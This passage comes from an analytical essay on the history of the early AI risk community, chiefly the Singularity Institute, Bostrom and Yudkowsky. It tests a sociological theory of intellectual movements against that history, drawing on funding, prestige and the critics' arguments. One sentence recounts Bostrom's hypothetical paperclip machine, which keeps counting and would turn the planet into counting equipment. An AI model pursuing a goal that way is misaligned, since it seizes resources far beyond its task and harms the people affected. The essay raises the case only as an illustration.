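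Muehlhauser had read Karnofsky's post in draft and agreed that its complaints were either correct, especially about the institute's past competence, or incorrect but not yet answered in clear writing. He accepted that the institute lacked impressive endorsements and said that, as far as he knew, it hadn't tried very hard to get them. He did cite the discussion of Friendly AI in Russell and Norvig's textbook. He disputed Karnofsky's use of worldly success as a measure of rationality, joking that people who wanted success would do better to inherit a billion dollars.

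Muehlhauser made his frankest admissions in the discussion under Karnofsky's post. He wrote that when he started at the institute as an intern in April 2011, he felt uncomfortable suggesting that anyone donate, because he could see it from the inside. The institute had no strategic plan or working donor database until that autumn. When a colleague suggested that the improvements since then had depended on more money, Muehlhauser disagreed, saying that many had cost little and came straight out of *Nonprofits for Dummies*. He blamed their earlier absence on "a gap in general rationality". Yudkowsky wrote that he had known he couldn't run the organisation and had kept looking for people who could.

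The admission was awkward for a group that hoped to teach rationality to others, but it also made the institute a little more credible, because Karnofsky counted Muehlhauser's candour in its favour.

### Efforts to gain prestige

The staff began seeking academic recognition before Karnofsky's post. In early 2011 Anna Salamon and Shulman were trying to publish the institute's ideas wherever in academia they might fit, partly to improve its prestige. Peter de Blanc and Steve Rayhawk were preparing work for that year's conference on artificial general intelligence, which Yudkowsky planned to attend in the hope of meeting future members of a Friendly AI team. Michael Vassar also proposed a panel of experts, partly to show that the institute could make sense of difficult evidence.

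Muehlhauser did this more systematically. He expected more peer-reviewed publications in 2012 than in all the institute's previous years combined, and he had a dozen papers in progress, on which remote collaborators would work at least 80% of the hours. He also hired Rachael Briggs, a philosopher whose papers on decision theory had twice appeared in an annual selection of the best work in philosophy, to explain Yudkowsky's decision theory in a leading journal.

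Hiring Briggs is a clear case of using donors' money to make up for missing credentials. An author's reputation might get a paper a more careful reading, but reviewers would still have to find the theory worth publishing.

The institute also funded the $1,000 prize that Bill Hibbard won in 2012. Participants in its November workshop on the mathematics of Friendly AI thought they had produced enough for one to three papers.

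Selling the Summit was a bigger step, because the conference had connected the institute to famous people, even if it had done little to persuade them. According to the Singularity Institute's newsletter, most of the proceeds went into a separate fund for a Friendly AI team, and the institute would still co-produce the conference in some later years. Muehlhauser was in effect giving up a platform to fund research, the kind of achievement Karnofsky had asked to see.

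### Was the lack of recognition evidence against the argument?

The lack of expert endorsement was some evidence against the argument, but how much depends on whether experts had considered the argument or ignored it. Suppose experts ignore 90% of sound arguments from unknown outsiders and 98% of unsound ones. Someone who thought the argument 50% likely to be sound should then drop only to about 48% on learning that experts had ignored it. Now suppose experts had studied the argument carefully, and that they reject 20% of the sound arguments they study and 80% of the unsound ones. If they rejected this one, the same person should drop to 20%.

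These numbers are invented, but the institute's situation in 2011 was closer to the first case. By Karnofsky's account, the famous people mostly ignored the argument. Some well-qualified people, including Robin Hanson and the acquaintances Karnofsky consulted, had considered it and disagreed, and their disagreement deserved more weight than the others' silence. Dario Amodei, later the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, took part in the call with Tallinn. He suspected that the ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were too vague to apply to whatever actually happened. He could accept that AI might be dangerous and still doubt that anyone knew what form the danger would take, or whether attempts to prevent it would bring it about.

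The institute's poor record was stronger evidence about its staff than about its argument. Experts may overlook a good argument for decades, but an able team with a steady income should have produced something in 11 years, at least a working donor database. Donors have to judge the people as well as the idea, and Karnofsky wrote that he would have been extremely wary of funding the institute even if he had fully accepted its mission.

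Karnofsky had kept the two questions separate from the start, so he could later take up AI risk as a cause without contradicting himself. In January 2014, in *Conversation on existential risk* (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014), he described himself as interested in global catastrophic risks, though he disliked drawing a sharp line between those that would end humanity and those that wouldn't. He later became executive director of Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation that made the risks of advanced AI one of its focus areas. Its programme officer for the subject was Daniel Dewey, who had worked on AI safety at Bostrom's institute in Oxford.

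Open Philanthropy also became the largest-ever donor to MIRI, which Karnofsky had once advised people not to fund. MIRI reports receiving $15,925,143 from Open Philanthropy, nearly ten times what Thiel's foundation gave.

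## Whether the community's complaints and members fit the profile

Frickel and Gross's proposition is about people who have both high status and a complaint. The early AI risk community had complaints about AI researchers, academics in general, philosophers and other futurists. Its members were unknown to some of these groups and leading figures in others, so whether they fit the proposition depends partly on which complaint is considered.

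### What they were complaining about

The best-known complaint was that AI researchers gave too little thought to what goals a very capable machine would have. This concerned something central to the field. According to Burden and colleagues, AI research in the 2000s was moving towards treating a system as a rational agent that acts to maximise expected value. A researcher who works this way usually takes the goal as given and studies how to achieve it. Yudkowsky and Bostrom accepted this view of AI systems but asked where the goal would come from.

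Yudkowsky's answer, in "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (2004), was that a powerful AI should do what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster" and were more the people they wished to be, wherever those wishes agreed. He meant this as a design philosophy and left open how much agreement would be enough. Giving the machine a modest goal wouldn't avoid the difficulty. Bostrom later imagined a machine whose task was to make one million paperclips and then shut down. It could never be completely certain that it had counted correctly, so it would have a reason to keep counting and to turn the planet into equipment for counting.

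Yudkowsky had no standing in AI when he made this complaint. Hibbard, Omohundro and Legg made versions of it too. All three had doctorates and some experience in computing, but none was a leader of the field.

Bostrom also complained in 2003 that there was "no warrant for dismissing the possibility" of machines with greater-than-human intelligence within 50 years. Following the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, Gleiberman (2023) objects in *Effective Altruism* that this way of arguing reverses the burden of proof, because nobody can prove that a speculative technology will never exist, and that policymakers who plan for one may neglect more immediate problems. That is a fair warning, but Bostrom was asking people to take the possibility seriously, which can be reasonable even when the danger is uncertain.

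Yudkowsky and Hanson complained more broadly that academics often reasoned badly and that universities rewarded the wrong work. In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote a long series of blog posts on quantum physics, partly to argue that physicists should already have accepted the "many worlds" interpretation and that scientific training doesn't teach people to weigh evidence properly. Hanson had argued since the 1990s that betting markets would do more than the existing academic system to reward researchers for being right. Hanson made this complaint from inside a university and Yudkowsky from outside. The complaint had little to do with AI, but it gave LessWrong's readers a reason not to be discouraged when experts ignored the argument about AI.

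Bostrom was more of an insider when he complained that scholars neglected human extinction. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003) he addressed utilitarians, who judge acts by how much wellbeing they produce. He estimated that colonising nearby galaxies one second sooner could allow more than 10<sup>29</sup> additional people to live. Although this could be a reason for utilitarians to favour developing technology as fast as possible, Bostrom thought reducing existential risk mattered much more.

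Suppose, for example, that people could use the resources of space for a billion years. A year's delay would lose about a billionth of the total value, while cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save a hundredth of it. That reduction in risk would be worth a delay of ten million years.

Bostrom was complaining that utilitarians had overlooked a consequence of their own view, not attacking its central ideas. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart had already argued in 1973 that utilitarians should count future generations equally. Bostrom was a few years past his doctorate when he made the complaint. Chalmers, who made a similar one about the Singularity in 2010, was much more eminent.

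Some members of the community also thought other futurists were too hopeful. Kurzweil predicted that the Singularity would come in 2045 and that the 21st century would bring 20,000 years' worth of technological progress. Vinge, however, had warned in 1993 that the Singularity might lead to the "physical extinction of the human race".

Gleiberman describes how Bostrom, James Hughes and David Pearce distanced themselves from the Extropians, mostly libertarian transhumanists who wanted faster technological progress. In a 2002 strategy document, Hughes urged transhumanists to reject their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and support government action to make new technologies safe. These critics had high standing among the people they criticised. They led organisations such as the World Transhumanist Association, and Yudkowsky was well known on the movement's mailing lists.

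| Complaint | Who made it | Their standing in the field they criticised |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers ignored the goals of future machines | Yudkowsky, Hibbard, Omohundro, Legg | None to moderate |
| Academics reasoned badly and rewarded the wrong work | Yudkowsky, Hanson | None for Yudkowsky, tenured professor for Hanson |
| Philosophers and other scholars neglected extinction or the Singularity | Bostrom from 2002, Chalmers in 2010 | Junior for Bostrom, very high for Chalmers |
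| Futurists were too hopeful or careless | Bostrom, Hughes, Pearce, Yudkowsky | High |

The proposition therefore fits the community best in transhumanism, which had the least prestige of these fields. It fits worst in AI, and only the complaint about AI research set this community apart from other people who worried about the future.

### Whether complaining was risky

Frickel and Gross expect movements to start with people whose careers can survive dissent, but much of the early community, including Yudkowsky and Dai, had no academic career to damage. Hanson had tenure for most of the period. Legg and the Oxford researchers on short contracts had more to lose.

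The risk was greater for people who depended on AI departments. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) draws on interviews about AI safety from 2016 onwards. A computer science professor said that he might spend more time on the subject if he "were a better person", but that he would stop getting funding and couldn't support as many students. A graduate student said that the arguments for AI safety had seemed to conflict with what he knew about machine learning, but that thinking about the ethics of future generations had changed his mind.

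These interviews date from a time when large donors had begun to fund AI safety research. A professor in 2005 would have had at least as much to fear and almost no other source of funding, which helps explain why the early community included so few people from AI departments. Most of the people who complained got their income elsewhere. Frickel and Gross's reasoning about risk therefore seems right here, even though the founders did not have high status.

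Frickel and Gross also think that ambition can't fully explain why people join a movement, because joining is so risky. This argument is weaker for the Singularity Institute, because joining it wasn't risky for someone without a career elsewhere and could even provide one. Muehlhauser went from intern to executive director in seven months. He may have been entirely sincere, and Carl Shulman could probably have earned more in law or finance, but their decision to join is weaker evidence of sincerity than it would be for a lecturer who might lose a job.

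### Whether it was a movement by 2012

By about 2008 the community had most of the features of a scientific/intellectual movement (SIM). Its programme was to work out how to give advanced machines safe goals before anyone built them. It also had two institutes, an academic book, regular conferences and a popular blog. Hanson and Goertzel disputed much of the programme, but according to *R5*, Frickel and Gross allow for some internal struggle as long as participants consciously orient themselves towards the core idea.

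It is less clear that the community met with resistance, since most AI researchers ignored it. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, said in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics had dismissed work on alignment, which means making AI act in accordance with human values, as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, compared academics' suspicion to what people feel towards "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion".

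I think this kind of dismissal counts as resistance, because it can keep people out of jobs and journals as effectively as open hostility. The Asilomar panel had also been openly sceptical in 2009.

The Singularity Institute fits less well Frickel and Gross's idea that a SIM tries to change who has power and attention within a field. It wanted AI researchers to adopt its ideas, and by 2011 its staff were trying to publish more, but for most of the period it put more effort into building its own audience than into winning over AI departments.

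That habit lasted until at least 2023, when Krueger listed the reasons that AI safety researchers outside universities gave for not publishing in the usual machine learning venues. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it. People who feel this way have partly given up on changing the field from within. The Oxford institute tried harder, but mostly in philosophy and public policy.

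But a SIM doesn't have to be large or successful. Daniel Little suggested in Understanding Society that scholars who explain society through "social mechanisms" might be a SIM in the making. They were a relatively small group, dissatisfied with the accepted view of causation and competing for resources and prestige. The AI risk community of 2008 was at least as well organised, though Little's scholars worked at centres of influence in their own subject. It seems reasonable to call the community a small SIM, most of whose members worked outside the field they most wanted to change.

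The AI risk community was less like a social movement than a scientific or intellectual one. Frickel and Gross distinguish the two partly by scale and by what people risk. Social movements involve far more people, seek changes that the general public would notice, and sometimes expose their members to prison or death. Their leaders have rarely come from the elite. The AI risk community had the large aims and some of the low-status leaders of a social movement, but it had at most a few hundred active members, who risked little more than their reputations.

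The institute's "movement-building" was mainly a search for researchers, donors and readers. Advocates turned to a mass audience much later. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that ControlAI, a campaign group, had paid for a YouTube collaboration that drew 1.6 million views, and described such videos as a change of strategy. For the previous decade, wealthy donors had funded efforts to persuade elite institutions.

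Alternatively, the community may have been only a circle of friends and correspondents until established AI researchers joined. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) gives some support for this, dating the substantial formalisation of AI safety as a field to the mid-2010s. But it also traces the field's intellectual roots to Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter and Bostrom's 2014 book, and people may work together for years before anyone recognises their subject as a field.

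Many eminent AI researchers joined the community after 2012. *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, and the Future of Life Institute began the same year, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, call 2015 a turning point because Elon Musk gave the new institute $10 million and helped found OpenAI. In 2016 Stuart Russell founded a centre for AI safety at Berkeley, and Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and others published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which helped bring the subject into mainstream research. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton have both won the Turing Award, computing's most famous prize. In 2023 Bengio signed a call to pause AI development, and Hinton resigned from Google over the risks.

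The result could reverse depending on when the SIM emerged. The people who started it had little standing in AI if it emerged by 2008, but if it emerged in 2015, Russell and other eminent people were there at the beginning, as Frickel and Gross would expect. The later date is hard to defend, because the people who arrived in 2015 found arguments, organisations and donors already in place. Frickel and Gross list jobs, money and prestige among the things that help movements succeed, so the events of 2014 to 2016 look more like the success of an existing movement than the start of one.

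### The case that outsiders did it

The simplest interpretation is that outsiders started the movement and the high-status proposition was wrong about it. Yudkowsky had no degree, university post or peer-reviewed paper when he complained about AI research, and in late 2011 he still had no colleague with a PhD. The subject also had little prestige. HOLO's *AGI Hype Mirrors Conspiracy Thinking, Experts Argue* (2025) describes a feature by the journalist Will Douglas Heaven on how general AI went from "crackpot stuff" in the early 2000s to a mainstream idea.

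Recent writers, including critics, also emphasise the community's distance from universities. *Whose Safety?* (2026) calls AI safety an insular community that has developed "mainly outside of the academy". Transformer's article traces modern alignment work to Yudkowsky and argues that by avoiding slow journals and formal credentials, AI safety researchers gave up outside scrutiny and some of the trust people place in scientists.

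These writers mostly discuss the community of the 2020s, so their descriptions don't automatically apply to 2000–2012. One of Taillandier and colleagues' interviewees was talking about effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and not specifically about the early AI risk community, when they said that "everybody is self-taught". "Everybody" included Yudkowsky, the hedge fund employees who started GiveWell, and the philosophers who started Giving What We Can. The philosophers had academic standing, even though they had taught themselves about global poverty.

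Transformer's article also compresses the early history by saying that "a handful of established academics" brought alignment to machine learning researchers in the decade or so after the Singularity Institute's founding. Its examples are Bostrom's 2003 philosophy paper, published when he was on an early-career fellowship, and Russell's centre, which opened 16 years after the institute. Those dates support the importance of outsiders more strongly than the article's summary does.

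The main objection is that Bostrom wasn't an academic outsider. By 2002, around the time Yudkowsky changed his mind, he was writing about the danger of badly programmed superintelligence, and he already had a doctorate and a lectureship at Yale. Without him, the movement might have remained a mailing list and a small charity. But his standing was in philosophy, where he was still junior in 2002. Even if he had been the only person complaining, he would have looked more like Garfinkel in the 1950s than like an eminent professor turning against the orthodoxy.

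The case counts somewhat against the proposition but would not contradict it even if the founders were all outsiders, because the proposition is about likelihood.

### The case that it was a well-funded elite

Some critics see the same people as part of a powerful network. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, which introduces their work, is about how building general AI became a dominant goal and why technology companies are spending so much on it. Gebru and Torres argue that these overlapping ideologies have roots in eugenics and motivate much of the effort to build general AI.

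This is mainly a thesis about where ideas came from. It could be true of people who had no influence when they took up those ideas, so it doesn't establish that the early AI risk community was an elite. The community certainly had transhumanist origins, as SL4 and the careers of its founders show, but transhumanism was a poor way to gain academic prestige in 2000.

Gleiberman deals more directly with the late 1990s and 2000s. She calls effective altruism a "Trojan horse for transhumanism" and argues that transhumanists began to stress safety because their earlier optimism had become a liability. In her view, admitting that new technologies were dangerous let them protect themselves from criticism while still promoting them. She notes that Bostrom has said it would be "a huge tragedy" if people never developed machine intelligence.

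Hughes's strategy document is good evidence for her account, since he openly recommended emphasizing safety to win public support. Yudkowsky's change of mind is harder to explain as a tactic. In 2002 the Singularity Institute was still telling donors that the Singularity was the most effective way to do good with a given amount of money. Late that year he gave up his plans to write code, which weakened that appeal and was somewhat embarrassing. Both accounts may be partly right, because the worries of sincere people can also help their movement's reputation.

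Gleiberman's history, however, suggests that the early community didn't have high standing. She writes that people had considered transhumanism "the realm of internet cranks and science fiction junkies", and that Bostrom and his allies wanted academics and policymakers to take it seriously. People who already had high status wouldn't have needed to seek this recognition.

The best evidence for an elite network is the access its members had to rich people. According to Campos and Schiff, Yudkowsky introduced Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg to Peter Thiel, who became DeepMind's first investor. Yudkowsky could connect founders with an investor even though he had no say over hiring in any AI department.

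But neither institute had much money before 2013. Campos and Schiff report that Open Philanthropy alone had granted $330 million to reduce risks from AI by 2023. They contrast an "elite-led project" with mass movements such as environmentalism, but they are describing a sector that grew over two decades and, they say, started modestly with a few private donors. They also call the Oxford institute the "first large academic center" of its kind and date it to 2003, although it opened in 2005 with a handful of researchers.

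Ahmed and colleagues' 2023 study, on which *Whose Safety?* draws, also describes a later community, one of alignment, evaluation and governance researchers who share methods and a commitment to preventing catastrophe, and whose funding overlaps. Members of the early community shared that commitment and worked in one another's institutions. But in 2012 most of the organisations and funders that now connect AI safety researchers either didn't exist or hadn't taken up the subject.

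Knowing rich people is also different from having standing among intellectuals. Thiel's support belongs under Frickel and Gross's second proposition, about resources, and it helps explain how a movement could start without high-status members. The early community was better connected than the word "outsiders" suggests, but it was not an academic elite.

### The case that it needed insiders to succeed

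A defender of Frickel and Gross could accept that outsiders came first but point out how little they achieved. In its first 12 years, the Singularity Institute persuaded few AI researchers, published little in journals and struggled to hire mathematicians. The subject grew rapidly once people such as Russell and Musk took it up. Perhaps low-status founders can keep an idea alive but need eminent allies before others will act on it.

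Holden Karnofsky's change of mind seems to fit the profile. In 2011 he counted the silence of experts against the Singularity Institute. Taillandier and colleagues report that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and an open letter from the Future of Life Institute later changed his view of AI risk. Open Philanthropy then made the subject a priority, and its grants paid for much of the field's growth.

Karnofsky's conclusion fits this interpretation poorly, though. By 2016 he thought that no academic field had the relevant expertise on risks from advanced AI, and he knew of nobody who had clearly thought more about the subject than Bostrom or the staff of MIRI, the former Singularity Institute. The letter and the book therefore helped persuade him that standing in AI was a poor guide to who understood the problem.

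Neural networks also became much more capable from 2012, so an AI researcher who had dismissed the idea of superintelligence in 2005 might have taken it seriously ten years later regardless of who else did. Better technology could explain both why eminent people joined and why the subject grew. The early community also helped to recruit some of its eminent allies, as when Jaan Tallinn persuaded Huw Price to help found the Cambridge centre. The support of eminent people was therefore partly a result of the movement's own efforts, although it could still help the movement afterwards.

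High status alone was not enough, since Bill Joy's warning in 2000 produced no organisation. Eminent people seem to have made more difference when a community already existed to work with them.

A more basic problem with this defence is that the proposition about high status concerns whether a movement emerges, while slow growth followed by rapid growth is evidence about whether it succeeds. The history supports what Frickel and Gross say about jobs, money and prestige, but it doesn't support their expectation about who would start the movement, unless the movement is dated from 2015.

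### The case that the proposition can't classify it

The community may have been too mixed to serve as a test of the proposition. Its members had different occupations, complained about different things and disagreed about how dangerous AI was. The phrase "the central intellectual tendencies of the day" is also vague, and Muehlhauser's 2014 interview with Frickel does not clarify it.

The community was mixed, but the proposition can still be applied to each complaint separately. The people who complained about AI research in about 2002 had little or no standing in AI. Bostrom, who complained in 2002 that philosophers neglected extinction, was then a well-trained junior scholar, whom Frickel and Gross would consider fairly well placed but not eminent. Chalmers was eminent in 2010, but by then other people had been making the argument for years.

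This approach works only if the critic chooses the complaint and the date before looking at who was involved. Otherwise a defender of the proposition can always look for a field in which the founders ranked highly. Here that field would be transhumanism, where Bostrom was a leader and Yudkowsky was well known, but this would show only that the two had high status among people whom most academics ignored.
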